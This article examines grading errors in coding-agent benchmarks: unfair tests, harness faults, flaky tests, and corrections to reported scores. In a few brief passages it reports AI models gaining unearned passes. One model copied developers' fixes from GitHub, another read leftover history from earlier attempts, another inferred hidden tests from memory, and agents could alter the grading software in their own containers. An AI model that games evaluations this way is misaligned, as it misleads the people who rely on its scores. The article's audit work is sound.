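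Some broken tasks have low-coverage tests, which cause false positives rather than false negatives. For 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks, this was the category the engineers chose most often. The agent review chose it for 4.1%, or about 30 tasks. If all of these were among the tasks counted as broken, subtracting them leaves about 180 tasks (25% of the benchmark) from the engineers and 170 (23%) from the agent review. The two reviews therefore nearly agree on how many tasks have problems that could make correct code fail, though they may not have picked the same tasks. Where the agent review had assigned a category, the engineers' judgements overlapped with it 74% of the time.

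Scale AI, which developed SWE-Bench Pro, did not dispute this when it revised the benchmark in October. Dan and colleagues, who work at Scale AI and the startup Reflection AI, cite OpenAI's estimate and report that they repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks (66%). This is more than twice OpenAI's figure, but much of the difference comes from problems with the grading software. They attribute 141 of the repairs and removals (19% of all tasks) to unstated requirements and another 15 to instructions that contradict the tests.

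Even the 141 may include some harmless cases. Dan and colleagues repaired 119 of them, mostly by briefly stating something the tests already enforced, such as an exact value or an ordering. Only 25 of those repairs fixed a problem that an audit had flagged and an engineer had confirmed. The other 94 came from a final pass over the whole benchmark, when the team may well have added details that most systems were already getting right. They discarded the remaining 22 tasks because the tests depended on how the developer wrote the code, and stating that would have given away the solution.

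Other repairs clearly mattered. Dan and colleagues report results for 27 tasks with repaired instructions. Every configuration they tried on the old version had failed 18 of these tasks, and all the frontier systems now solve 15. Some of those systems are newer than the ones that failed, so the clearer text may not explain all of the improvement.

Aggarwal and Hu had two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, score every task in both benchmarks. They counted a task as overspecified only if both gave it a 3 or a 4:

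| Audit | Benchmark | Tasks | What the auditors counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brand and Denain | SWE-bench Verified | 5–10% (estimate) | Unclear issues and overly strict tests |
| OpenAI, February 2026 | SWE-bench Verified | 16.4% (minimum) | Serious problems in the tests or the description |
| Aggarwal and Hu | SWE-bench Verified | 23% | Tests that some reasonable fix would fail |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | SWE-Bench Pro | 27% or 34% | All four categories |
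| Dan and colleagues | SWE-Bench Pro | 19% | Unstated requirements only |
| Aggarwal and Hu | SWE-Bench Pro | 35% | Tests that some reasonable fix would fail |

The two models did well on tasks with known answers. They flagged 89% of 112 tasks that earlier human audits had found overly strict, and only 4% of 94 that seemed fine. But these were clear cases. All three of OpenAI's reviewers had approved each of the 94 tasks, and at least 90% of the top systems had solved it. All 94 came from SWE-bench Verified, so the false alarm rate on SWE-Bench Pro is unknown. The models also saw only the task and the tests, not the repository, so they may have flagged details that the surrounding code would have settled.

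### From unfair tests to failed patches

A test can be unfair without rejecting any correct patches. The two models flagged four of the 94 supposedly fine tasks. In each case the test did require a particular choice that the task never stated, such as an exact error message or the order of a list, but nearly all the leading systems made that choice anyway. Counting false negatives therefore requires looking at the patches that failed.

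Aggarwal and Hu tried this with the 30 best public submissions to SWE-bench Verified, which solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others. Because the flagged tasks might simply be harder, the researchers collected 2,186 patches for them that had failed the fail-to-pass tests without breaking any regression test. They then asked Claude Opus 5.5 to loosen any test requirements that the task's text didn't state. The loosened tests had to reject the unrepaired code and accept both the reference solution and the patches that had passed before. Of the 2,186 patches, 1,331 (61%) passed the loosened tests.

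Loosening any test lets more patches through, including wrong ones. As a control, the researchers made the model loosen the tests of 79 tasks that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the failed patches passed. Most of these came from five tasks. The researchers inspected some of the patches for each, and in four of the five tasks the patches fixed the reported case but missed a related one. In a fairer comparison, they gave the model the same instructions for both groups and let it decline. It left all 79 control tasks alone, and its changes to the flagged tasks let 49% of the failed patches through. (The model was also one of the two judges, so it was partly repeating its own opinion.)

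The 1,331 patches are about 9% of the 15,000 trials (30 systems attempting 500 tasks each). Aggarwal and Hu call the resulting score gains an upper bound, since a patch can pass the loosened tests and still be wrong. For example, the new test for a pylint task accepts any absolute path that contains "pylint", including `/tmp/pylint`, which the issue doesn't support. The method could also miss false negatives, because it doesn't count tasks that only one judge flagged. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), maintainers found few false negatives, though the sample was small.

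Supplying the missing information is a more direct way to find out whether a system failed for lack of it. In *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (2026), GPT-4o wrote configuration files for cloud services in 183 tasks. After a chance to repair them, 14 of the files still failed a check of policy rules. Many of these rules required particular names, such as a storage bucket called "example", that the task did not mention. When the researchers added the rules to the prompt, 11 of the 14 passed. The rules may have helped in other ways as well, because six files that had failed a different check also passed, but most of the policy failures seem to have had little to do with ability.

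Unfair tests also affect comparisons between systems. Du and colleagues recalculated the CooperBench scores of three systems released by other researchers, using only the 469 feature pairs they considered valid. The systems passed 59%, 66% and 74% of these pairs. By subtraction, all three passed between 28% and 30% of the 183 excluded pairs. The unfair tests lowered all three scores and mostly hid the differences between the systems, but did not reverse their order.

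The same exclusions did change the position of Du and colleagues' own system, Relic, from half a point behind the best of the other three systems to 4.7 points ahead. The team audited the benchmark while running Relic on it, and Relic had passed only 21 of the 144 excluded pairs for which it had a result. Most of the defects they listed look real, and they excluded every pair that a listed defect affected. But a team that looks for unfair tests while studying its own system's failures will tend to find the ones that hurt that system. Ideally, auditors should finalize the list of bad tasks before anyone sees the results.

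### Passing an unfair test from memory

Some systems do pass tests with hidden requirements. They may have guessed the missing detail, inferred it from the repository, or memorized it during training. SWE-bench's tasks come from popular open-source projects whose later versions, including the developers' fixes, are widely available online and presumably in the training data.

In django-14725, the tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which stops a form from creating new records. The issue doesn't ask for a parameter with that name. While working on this task, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had perhaps added `edit_only` "around 4.1 or 4.2". Django did add it in 4.1. The model decided to implement the parameter because the hidden tests would check the new behaviour.

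A pass that depends on remembered details is not a false positive if the code works. It resembles the leaked answers in *SWE-Bench+*, where the patch was correct but the system hadn't needed to work it out. However, a leaked answer is available to every system, while memories vary from model to model. Suppose that 16 of 100 tasks have hidden requirements, and that two models write working code for all 100. A model that never matches the hidden details scores 84%, and one that remembers them for eight of the 16 tasks scores 92%. The two are equally good at programming, and the 8-point gap comes entirely from what they happened to see in training.

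OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company's audit had identified as almost impossible. To find out how much models remember, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models (GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview) about every task in SWE-bench Verified, for up to 15 turns each. All three could reproduce the developer's fix or specific wording from the description for at least some tasks. Gemini could recite details of both the fix and the description when given only a task's ID. This shows that the models had seen the material, but not how often they use it in an ordinary attempt. Aggarwal and Hu suggest separating memory from inference by asking models for the unstated details with and without access to the repository, and by comparing models released at different times.

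A system with internet access can also look up the answer. When Dan and colleagues ran SWE-Bench Pro with internet access, one frontier model copied the developer's solution from GitHub word for word on 351 of the tasks it solved. With GitHub blocked, it solved only 237 of those. Some of the other 114 were probably too hard for the model, and others may have had requirements that it could learn only from the original fix. Blocking GitHub does not prevent a model from reproducing solutions it memorized in training.

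Memory also makes unfair tests harder to find. OpenAI and Brand and Denain started from tasks that systems had failed, so they would have overlooked an unfair test that most models pass because they know the upstream project. Aggarwal and Hu's method doesn't start from failed tasks, and it flagged 5% of the tasks that at least 90% of the top submissions had solved. A new model that isn't among those submissions, or one trained without the relevant code, could write a good fix for one of the flagged tasks and still fail its tests.

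## Harness faults: how correct code fails for reasons outside the code

A fair test can still fail correct code if the environment it runs in breaks. The container may lack a program that the tests need, a package may have changed since the benchmark came out, or the machine may run out of memory. These failures often look the same as failures caused by wrong code, because a required test that never ran usually counts as failed.

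The most detailed recent count of such faults is for Terminal-Bench, a benchmark in which agents do jobs at a command line, such as building a Linux kernel or training a small model. Each task has a container, a reference solution, tests, and limits on time, memory and processors. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks as Software*, audited the 89 tasks of version 2.0. The tasks had gone through human review and red-teaming before release, but 28 of them still needed repairs:

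| Defect | Tasks affected |
|---|---|
| The instructions and the tests disagree | 16 |
| Drift: something outside the task changed after release | 12 |
| Environment: the time, memory, processors or system set-up get in the way | 8 |

Some tasks have more than one defect. The first row mostly covers unfair tests like those in the previous section, and the other two rows cover harness faults. No task appears in both harness-fault rows, so harness faults affected 20 tasks, or 22% of the benchmark.

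### Building the environment

In 2024 OpenAI named unreliable environments as one of the three main problems with SWE-bench, because tests could fail regardless of the solution. Containers helped, but some tasks still don't run everywhere. Epoch AI leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page. Some have tests that need network access, which Epoch blocks so that models can't look up the answers. Others need package versions that don't work with the task's version of the project.

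AI companies have left out tasks too. The same page reports that Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 tasks and OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477. OpenAI had also used 477 for o3 and o4-mini because of infrastructure problems, according to Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard*. Anthropic later fixed the tasks it had skipped and used all 500.

Leaving out 16 tasks can change a score by at most 3.2 percentage points, and by that much only if a system solves every other task and none of these. The real effect is probably much smaller. Systems on SWE-bench's own leaderboard had solved 11 of the 16 at least once, and GPT-5 mini's score there would fall only from 59.9% to 59.8% without the 16.

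Keeping a broken environment in a benchmark can lower scores by several percentage points. The containers for Terminal-Bench 2.0 lacked procps, a standard set of programs for listing and stopping processes, and this crashed Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. According to Buchanan and colleagues, the Chinese AI company Z.ai fixed the environments for all 89 tasks and reported that these fixes alone raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%. A missing program affects only the systems that need it, so it distorts comparisons between systems as well as lowering scores.

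Many trials also fail before the agent has produced anything to grade. Before breaking down the outcomes of its trials, Buchanan's team removed the roughly 27% that had crashed containers, login errors, interruptions from the model's provider or similar problems. If a system solves 60% of tasks when everything works, but 27% of its trials break down at random and the harness counts them as failures, its score drops to about 44%.

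### The check of DeepSWE's reference solutions

Grading the reference solution can reveal a broken environment. If the solution fails, the fault is in the solution, the tests or the environment. Kim (2026), in *Auditing DeepSWE*, did this for all 113 DeepSWE tasks within days of the benchmark's release in May 2026. The check needs no AI model, and a full run took less than an hour and cost less than a dollar.

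On the first run, all 113 reference solutions failed. Kim reasoned that 113 tasks would not all break independently, and looked for one fault in something they shared. The cause was Kim's rented server, which had the container program Docker but not Docker Compose, an add-on that DeepSWE's grading software uses to start its containers. Every trial had stopped before reaching the tests. Kim installed the add-on, added a check that gives an obvious error if it is missing, and ran everything again.

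This time four reference solutions failed, for tasks in LangChain, Narwhals, Prometheus and skrub. Kim had been grading ten tasks at once, which might have overloaded the machine, so Kim reran each of the four alone. All four failed again. Kim left open whether the tasks were broken, the tests passed and failed unpredictably, or a package had changed since Datacurve built the containers. Unpredictable tests seem the least likely cause, since the failures repeated, but a test that fails most of the time could also fail on both runs.

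Datacurve revised the benchmark in June. *DeepSWE v1.1* (2026) reports that the company fixed dependencies that had changed and removed unreliable tests in some tasks. It isn't clear whether this repaired Kim's four tasks. Across the ten configurations that Datacurve ran on both versions, scores changed by between −3.8 and +9.1 points, averaging +0.9. These changes also reflect a new grading procedure and ordinary variation between runs.

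If the four tasks rejected every correct patch, the highest possible score on the original version would have been 96.5%. But they may have accepted some correct patches. According to Datacurve's *DeepSWE* page, the grader never uses the reference solution, so correct code can still pass a task whose only fault is in its reference solution.

### Dependencies and services that change

A task can work at release and break later. Suppose the instructions for building a container install a library without naming a version. Six months later, they install a newer version, which no longer has a function that the tests call. Saving the finished container prevents this, but it can't preserve a website that the tests visit or stop a security certificate in the test data from expiring.

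Drift affected 12 Terminal-Bench tasks within months of release. One would expect repairs to raise the pass rates, and for some tasks they did. But eight of the 12 had no defect other than drift, and the average pass rate on those eight fell by 4.6 points after the repairs. One rose, one stayed the same and six fell. (Most of these changes are small enough to be chance. The largest, a fall of 17 points, came from a fault that had been passing wrong answers, described at the end of this section.)

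Drift probably broke mostly the reference solutions, which Buchanan's team had to repair in six of the eight tasks. A reference solution is a fixed series of commands, so it fails if a download address stops working, whereas an agent can search for another address. Grading the reference solution again is therefore a good way to detect drift, but a failure doesn't show that agents' correct work was failing too.

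### Applying the patch and adding the tests

The harness next has to move the system's work to where the tests will run. In SWE-bench, correct code can fail at this step because the patch won't apply. DeepSWE originally ran its tests in the container where the agent had worked, so files or settings the agent left behind could affect the verdict. Since version 1.1, the harness collects the agent's commits and applies them in a fresh container. That makes the verdict easier to reproduce, but the harness ignores any work the agent didn't commit.

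The harness also has to add the hidden tests and any files they read. In a SWE-Bench Pro task based on flipt, an open-source tool for switching software features on and off, the harness copied a test but not its data files. Datacurve's audit found that 29 trials failed for this reason.

Each task had about 30 trials, so nearly every attempt at the flipt task must have failed this way. If Datacurve's judge counted all 29 failed attempts as correct code, one copying mistake produced about 13% of the roughly 216 false negatives in the SWE-Bench Pro sample.

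Benchmark makers normally check that the reference solution passes, which should catch a missing file. But a developer's change can include data files as well as code, in which case the reference solution supplies the missing files and passes, while everyone else's code fails. This may have happened with flipt.

### Memory and time limits

A container usually has two memory settings, the amount the machine reserves for it and a hard limit at which the machine stops it. Anthropic at first set both to the amount Terminal-Bench 2.0 recommends for each task, so even a brief spike in memory use could end a trial. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes what happened when the company varied the limit across six settings, with the same Claude model and tasks.

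When trials were strictly limited to the recommended memory and processing power, 5.8% ended in infrastructure errors. That rate fell to 2.1% with three times the recommended resources and to 0.5% with no limit. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no limit than with the strict one.

Correcting false negatives probably explains less than half of the gain in success rate from removing the resource limit. Going from the strict limit to three times the resources cut infrastructure errors by 3.7 percentage points, but the success rate changed no more than chance would explain. Anthropic found that most of the trials that had crashed were heading for failure anyway. Between three times the resources and unlimited resources, errors fell by another 1.6 points while the success rate rose by almost 4. Even if every crash avoided in this second step became a success, more than 2 points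 of that rise would remain unexplained.

Anthropic attributes the rest to approaches that work only with plenty of memory. In one Terminal-Bench task that involves fitting a statistical model, some AI models begin by installing a large set of Python data-science libraries. Under the strict limit, the container runs out of memory during the installation. Other models write the mathematics themselves with Python's standard library and stay within the limit. An agent that crashes during installation has not written correct code, so failing it isn't a false negative. The strict limit changes the task by rewarding approaches that use less memory.

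The effect is smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Anthropic ran each of 227 tasks ten times per memory setting and found that the success rate was 1.54 percentage points higher with five times the usual memory.

A resource limit can also be too tight for a correct solution. Contributors to Terminal-Bench 2.0 set the limits for their tasks from their own resource use, and in some tasks the reference solution, the tests or the agents' attempts ran into the memory or disk limit. Buchanan and colleagues changed the memory limit for seven tasks, the time limit for four and the number of processors for two. Their rule was to provide at least 1.5 times what the reference solution and the tests need. On the four tasks where the environment was the only problem, the pass rate rose by an average of 5 points after the repairs. It rose by more than 50 points on each of five tasks whose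 instructions and tests had disagreed, though two of those also had environment problems. Harness faults on this benchmark were about as common as unfair tests, but they appear to have lowered pass rates much less.

As with memory limits, a failure is a false negative if the tests run out of time on finished code, but if the agent runs out of time while still working, there may be no correct code to reject. On the repaired benchmark, the agent ran out of time in more than half of all failed trials. The share ranged from 18% with Google's Gemini CLI to 68% with Claude Code. When an agent runs out of time, the harness still grades whatever it has produced, and 11.8% of such trials pass, so some agents evidently keep working after they have a correct solution.

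Time limits can make one set-up look much better than another. At the standard limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher with OpenAI's own agent software, Codex, than with a simpler alternative, Terminus-2. When Buchanan and colleagues allowed up to 32 times as long, most of the gap disappeared, which suggests that it was mainly due to speed. According to Terminal-Bench, version 4.0 now gives agents eight hours for every task, which the leading models rarely or never reach.

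### Flaky tests and the all-tests-must-pass rule

A *flaky test* can pass or fail on the same code. Here is a made-up example for a cache, a temporary store that should keep a value for 50 milliseconds:

```python
cache.set("colour", "blue", lifetime=0.05)
assert cache.get("colour") == "blue"
```

For example, a test might store a value in a cache that discards values after 50 milliseconds, then read it back on the next line. Normally the second line runs almost immediately and the test passes. But on a busy machine, more than 50 milliseconds might pass between the two lines, so the cache correctly discards the value and the test fails. Other flaky tests depend on random numbers, the order in which the tests run, or a server that doesn't always respond.

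A test that fails once in 200 runs would hardly bother a developer, who can just run it again. It matters more in a grader that requires every test to pass, where small failure rates add up, as in the first section's example. With 50 required tests that each wrongly fail 0.5% of the time, independently of one another, the probability that a correct solution passes is

0.995^50 ≈ 0.778

so the grader rejects about 22% of correct solutions. To reject no more than 1%, each test could wrongly fail only about once in 5,000 runs.

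The 22% figure assumes that the tests fail independently. If all 50 tests fail only when a shared database doesn't start, which happens 0.5% of the time, they fail together and the grader rejects only 0.5% of correct solutions. Real test suites presumably fall in between, since tests in the same project tend to share some weak points.

Rerunning failed suites reduces false negatives from unreliable tests but adds false positives for unreliable code. If the harness runs the suite up to three times and accepts one clean run, the rejection rate in the independent case falls from 22% to about 1%. But a wrong program in which two processes occasionally interfere with each other might fail the tests half the time. Its chance of being accepted would then rise from 50% with a single run to 87.5% with up to three.

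### Reading the results

After the tests finish, the harness still has to interpret what they printed. Yu and colleagues found many errors at this step when they built UTBoost, their tool for adding tests to SWE-bench. In one Django task, the log reports a passing test on two lines:

```text
test_immutable_content_type (admin_inlines.tests.TestInlineAdminForm)
Regression for #9362 ... ok
```

SWE-bench's parser looked for lines ending in "ok" and took whatever came before as the test's name. When the output had the name on the first line and a developer's description on the second, the parser used the description instead, so it recorded a test called "Regression for #9362".

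If the log parser records the wrong name for a test, the error is often harmless, because the parser makes the same mistake on every log and the names still match. But if two tests have the same description, they share one entry in the results, and a pass can overwrite a failure. In one Django task, the parser failed to read 55 of the regression tests correctly. A patch can pass even if it breaks a test that isn't properly listed as required.

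Errors of this kind affected the lists of required tests for 164 of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite and 271 of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. After repairing the parser, Yu and colleagues found 64 wrong patches in Lite and 79 in Verified that had passed. UTBoost's new tests also caught nearly all of those in Lite, but almost none of those in Verified. Judging by the totals they give, 77 of the 169 wrong patches they found in Verified, nearly half, were found only through the repaired parser, so weak tests were not the reason these had passed.

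The parser could also have failed correct patches. If a warning appears in the middle of a test's output in one run but not in another, the parser may extract a different test name, and the harness then treats the required test as missing. Yu and colleagues looked for errors among patches that had passed, so their counts don't include these cases.

Other benchmarks compare an answer with a stored value, and this comparison can also go wrong. CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce published results by running the original code. Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on it. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* reports that one of the company's researchers then found several faults: the grader rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…", some task descriptions were ambiguous, and some tasks had random results that nobody could reproduce exactly. After Anthropic fixed the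 bugs and switched to less restrictive agent software, the score rose to 95%.

The 53-point rise can't all count as grading errors, because less restrictive agent software and clearer descriptions may have let the model solve tasks it really had failed before.

Bugs in shared grading code are especially damaging because they affect many tasks at once. Buchanan and colleagues also checked 34 tasks from a draft of Harbor-Index, a collection of tasks converted from many benchmarks into one format, and found that two such bugs affected 13 of them. One made the grader run the agent's program twice, and the other mishandled special characters. In several tasks from one source benchmark, the grader called an extra checking service when it shouldn't have and rejected correct reference solutions.

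### Which faults repeated runs reveal

Some harness faults occur at random, and others affect every run. Repeated runs reveal only the random ones. In the example with 50 slightly flaky tests, the reference solution passes a single run 78% of the time, so a benchmark maker who checks it once will probably notice nothing. Ten runs have a 92% chance of producing at least one failure. Identifying the flaky tests takes many more runs, since a test that fails once in 200 runs needs about 600 runs to have a 95% chance of failing at least once.

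These runs have to grade the same code each time. If the system makes a new attempt for every run, the results mix its inconsistency with the grader's. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified tasks and found that single-run scores could vary by 2.2 to 6.0 points. That range includes differences between the patches, so it can't be used to estimate how flaky the tests are.

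When a harness fault affects every trial, repetition can make the failure look like a reliable result. After 29 failures from several agents, the flipt task would have seemed extremely hard, and another hundred trials would have strengthened that impression. Reading the log of one failed trial would have been more useful, since it presumably showed that the tests couldn't find their files.

Many harness faults are consistent within one laboratory or one day but vary between laboratories or days. Kim's missing add-on caused the same failure 113 times on one machine and would not have done so on a machine with a complete installation. Anthropic has noticed pass rates changing with the time of day, probably because its models respond more slowly when demand is high, although it hasn't measured this formally. It suggests running evaluations at several times of day and on several days.

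The main ways of checking a grader therefore catch different faults:

| Fault | Does grading the same patch again reveal it? | Does grading the reference solution reveal it? |
|---|---|---|
| A flaky test | Yes, with enough runs | Yes, with enough runs |
| Missing data files | No | Yes, unless the reference solution includes the files |
| A package that changed after release | Not in runs on the same day | Often, if someone repeats the check later |
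| A memory limit that only just fits the reference solution | Only if memory use varies between runs | Usually not |
| A regression test missing from the required list | No | No |

### Harness faults that pass wrong code

Harness faults can also produce false positives, as they did when wrong patches got past SWE-bench's log parser. In `overfull-hbox`, a Terminal-Bench task about repairing a document's layout, a broken container build left the tests without the correct data to compare answers with, so they accepted wrong answers. After Buchanan and colleagues repaired the task, its pass rate fell from 53.3% to 36.7%. If the attempts before and after the repair were of similar quality, about three in ten of the original passes were false positives.

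Harness faults that pass incorrect code are easier to miss than those that fail correct code. A user whose working code scores zero has a reason to read the log and complain, but few people investigate a pass. Kim's check would also miss many of these faults, because a grader that accepts almost anything also accepts the reference solution. One can find them by submitting something that should fail, such as an empty patch, and checking whether it does.

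Leftovers from earlier trials can also raise scores. In some internal evaluations, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by reading the project history from previous attempts. Like a pass from a leaked answer, a pass obtained this way is poor evidence of ability even if the code is correct.

When tests run in the agent's own container, the agent can change the software that runs them, on purpose or by accident. DeepSWE's separate grading container prevents this. Version 1.1 also records every required test by name, so any that don't run because testing stopped early appear as missing or failed.

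## What grading errors do to reported scores and rankings

False positives raise a score and false negatives lower it, so a benchmark with many wrong verdicts can still produce a roughly correct score. The score can also be far off, and the benchmark can rank the worse of two systems first. The size and direction of the error depend on how often the grader makes each kind of mistake and on how good the systems are.

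Let p be a system's true success rate, the share of its trials that produce correct code. Let a be the chance that wrong code passes and b the chance that correct code fails. The grader passes a fraction 1 − b of the correct code and a fraction a of the wrong code, so the reported success rate is

q = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a

With invented error rates of a = 0.10 and b = 0.20, this gives:

| True success rate (p) | Reported success rate (q) | Share of passes that are wrong |
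|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 100% |
| 10% | 17% | 53% |
| 33% | 33% | 20% |
| 60% | 52% | 8% |
| 70% | 59% | 5% |
| 100% | 80% | 0% |

Suppose a test oracle passes a fraction a of incorrect programs and fails a fraction b of correct ones. If a is 10% and b is 20%, a system that never writes correct code scores 10%, and one that always does scores 80%. The two kinds of error cancel when the true success rate is a/(a + b), which is one third here. Systems below that rate score too high, and systems above it score too low. At a true rate of 10%, more than half of the programs that pass are incorrect.

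The errors also shrink the gaps between systems. If two systems have the same error rates, the reported gap is the true gap multiplied by 1 − a − b, here 0.7. A true gap of 10 points, such as 60% versus 70%, is therefore reported as 7 points. The random variation from the limited number of tasks doesn't shrink with the gap, so the benchmark needs about twice as many tasks (1/0.7² ≈ 2) to detect the same difference.

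### Correcting a score

Solving the equation for p gives the true rate:

p = (q − a)/(1 − a − b)

*Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978) showed that the share of people who test positive for a disease is a poor estimate of how common the disease is. Epidemiologists call the paper's correction the Rogan-Gladen estimator. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the same correction to language models that grade other models' answers.

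The formula fails when a + b = 1, because the denominator is zero. A grader with these error rates passes correct and wrong code equally often, so its verdicts carry no information about p. When a + b is close to 1, a small mistake in either rate causes a large mistake in the result.

The Rogan-Gladen estimator can return a success rate below 0% or above 100%. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) explains that the chosen error rates then could not have produced the observed score, whatever the true success rate. Those error rates may be wrong, or they may come from a population that differs from the one under study.

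If half the trials in Datacurve's audit of SWE-Bench Pro passed, its figures imply that 25% of wrong code passes and 37% of correct code fails. OpenAI reported a best score of 80.3% on the benchmark. Correcting that score with Datacurve's rates gives (0.803 − 0.25)/0.39, or more than 140%. Assuming a different pass rate doesn't solve the problem, because the audit's figures always put the highest possible score below 80.3%. The audit's error rates therefore can't be used to correct that score. The 30 audited tasks may have been worse than average, the language-model judge may have been too lenient, or the best system may have had far fewer false negatives than the systems in the audit.

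### Uncertain error rates

Even when the error rates do apply, an auditor has only estimated them from a sample. Suppose that n trials produced the reported score, and that the audit covered m correct programs and r wrong ones. In the notation used here, the formula that Edwards and colleagues give for the variance of the corrected score is

[q(1 − q)/n + p²b(1 − b)/m + (1 − p)²a(1 − a)/r] / (1 − a − b)²

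The first term comes from the limited number of benchmark tasks, and the other two come from the limited size of the audit. The denominator magnifies all three. For a system that scores 52% on 500 tasks, with a = 0.10 and b = 0.20 as before, the 95% margins of error are:

| Score | Size of the audit | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 52%, uncorrected | None | ±4.4 points |
| 60%, corrected | Error rates known exactly | ±6.3 points |
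| 60%, corrected | 1,000 trials (600 correct, 400 wrong) | ±7.0 points |
| 60%, corrected | 100 trials (60 correct, 40 wrong) | ±11.9 points |
| 60%, corrected | 50 trials (30 correct, 20 wrong) | ±15.7 points |

The raw score has the smallest margin of error, but that margin doesn't account for the score being 8 points too low. With a 50-trial audit, the corrected score is right on average but has a standard error of 8 points, so it is typically about as far from the truth as the raw score. If the true rate is near one third, the raw score has almost no bias, so correcting it only adds noise and makes the estimate less accurate.

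Edwards and colleagues show how large the effect can be in a survey of HIV among pregnant women in East Africa. Of 225 women, 12 (5.3%) tested positive. The correction lowers the estimated prevalence to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty arises because the test's false positive rate was estimated from only 32 uninfected people.

The formula assumes independent trials, but Datacurve's 900 trials are clustered. By the rough estimate in the second section, they are equivalent to only about 58 independent trials, which puts them near the bottom of the table.

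### Ceilings that systems exceed

An audit that counts bad tasks suggests a ceiling on scores, but it doesn't give a and b. OpenAI judged 82 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified to be flawed. If all 82 were unsolvable, the highest possible score would be 418/500, or 83.6%.

The best score at the time was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. OpenAI asked whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the dataset. If the ceiling were real, most of them would have come from the dataset. The leading system would have failed only about 3% of the sound tasks, compared with 10% six months earlier, and this threefold drop in real failures would have raised the reported score by only 6 points.

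However, GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. If a system scores 80.9% and 31 of its passes are on flawed tasks, it has failed about 11% of the sound ones. The same score could come from a system that has solved nearly all the sound tasks or from one that still has room to improve on them. Later results rule out the 83.6% ceiling. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Dong, Zhan and Hu, 2026) reports that the ten best submissions had together solved 91% of the tasks by September 2026. Those submissions must therefore have passed at least 37 of the 82 flawed tasks.

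OpenAI marked 200 of the 731 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro as broken in its agent-assisted review, and its engineers marked 249. If all of these were unsolvable, no system could score above 72.6% or 65.9%, respectively. But a single system had already scored 80.3%, the best reported result, which is 587 tasks. Even if that system solved every sound task, it must also have passed at least 56 of the 200 broken tasks, or 105 of the 249. If it solved 90% of the sound tasks, it passed more than half of the broken ones.

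Some of these passes may be false positives that inflate the score, because the "broken" tasks include about 30 or 69 whose tests check too little. But even if the best system passed all of those, it must also have passed at least 26 or 36 other broken tasks.

When a task description omits a detail that the tests require, a system that passes may have guessed the detail or inferred it from the surrounding code. Such a pass should stay in the score, although the task then partly measures how closely a model's coding habits match the original developer's. A formula that corrects for grading errors would also keep passes that came from memory or a copied fix, even though they are poor evidence of ability.

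Finally, the auditors may have wrongly judged some tasks to be flawed. If a task is sound, a pass on it needs no explanation, and the ceiling is higher than calculated. OpenAI's two reviews differ by 49 tasks, and that difference alone moves the ceiling by almost 7 points.

The repairs to SWE-Bench Pro are another reason not to treat the number of defective tasks as the number of points lost. Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks. They classified the main problem in 403 of these as one that makes correct solutions fail, and in 56 as one that makes the task easier than intended or lets incomplete solutions pass. If all 480 had been unsolvable, no system could have scored above 34%. Many of the defects evidently caused failures only occasionally, or only for some systems. On the repaired version, the best system solved 638 of 642 tasks, and at least one system solved each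 task, so defects no longer put a significant cap on scores.

### Errors cluster by task

False negatives are concentrated in particular tasks, whereas the formula gives every correct program the same chance of failing. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* measured this on SWE-Gym, a training collection built much like SWE-bench. A small model attempted each task eight times. In a sample of 512 tasks, 74% of those it never solved had a test that rejects correct fixes, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved.

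The link between unsolved tasks and overly strict tests is partly circular, since a test that rejects correct fixes is one reason a task goes unsolved. Still, it means that a task nobody solves is poor evidence of a model's limits. Difficulty doesn't seem to explain the whole link. Aggarwal and Hu compared SWE-bench Verified tasks of similar difficulty and found that, at every level, the success rate was more than 50 percentage points lower on tasks with overly strict tests.

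False positives are spread more evenly. In SWE-Gym, they made up 19% to 36% of the passing patches at every level of difficulty, and about half of the tasks with a passing patch had at least one false positive.

If the unfair tests are mostly on hard tasks, they reject more correct solutions from stronger systems. Suppose 20 of a benchmark's 100 tasks have tests that reject all correct code, and there are no false positives. A weak system writes correct code for 50 tasks, all with fair tests, and scores 50%. A strong system writes correct code for 75 tasks with fair tests and 15 with unfair ones, and scores 75%. The true gap is 40 points, but the reported gap is 25.

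A single error rate can't correct both scores. The strong system had 15 of its 90 correct solutions graded as wrong, so its b is 17%, while the weak system's is zero. Correcting both with 17% gives the strong system its true 90% but raises the weak one to 60%, 10 points too high.

### Errors differ between systems

Tests can also misgrade two equally able systems at different rates on the same tasks, because the systems make different mistakes. Among the 30 best submissions to SWE-bench Verified, the strengthened tests from SWE-ABS rejected 10.8% to 23.2% of passes, depending on the submission. Dong and colleagues found that chance alone doesn't explain this range. They estimated the real spread at about 2 points, while neighbours on the leaderboard are typically 0.2 to 0.4 points apart.

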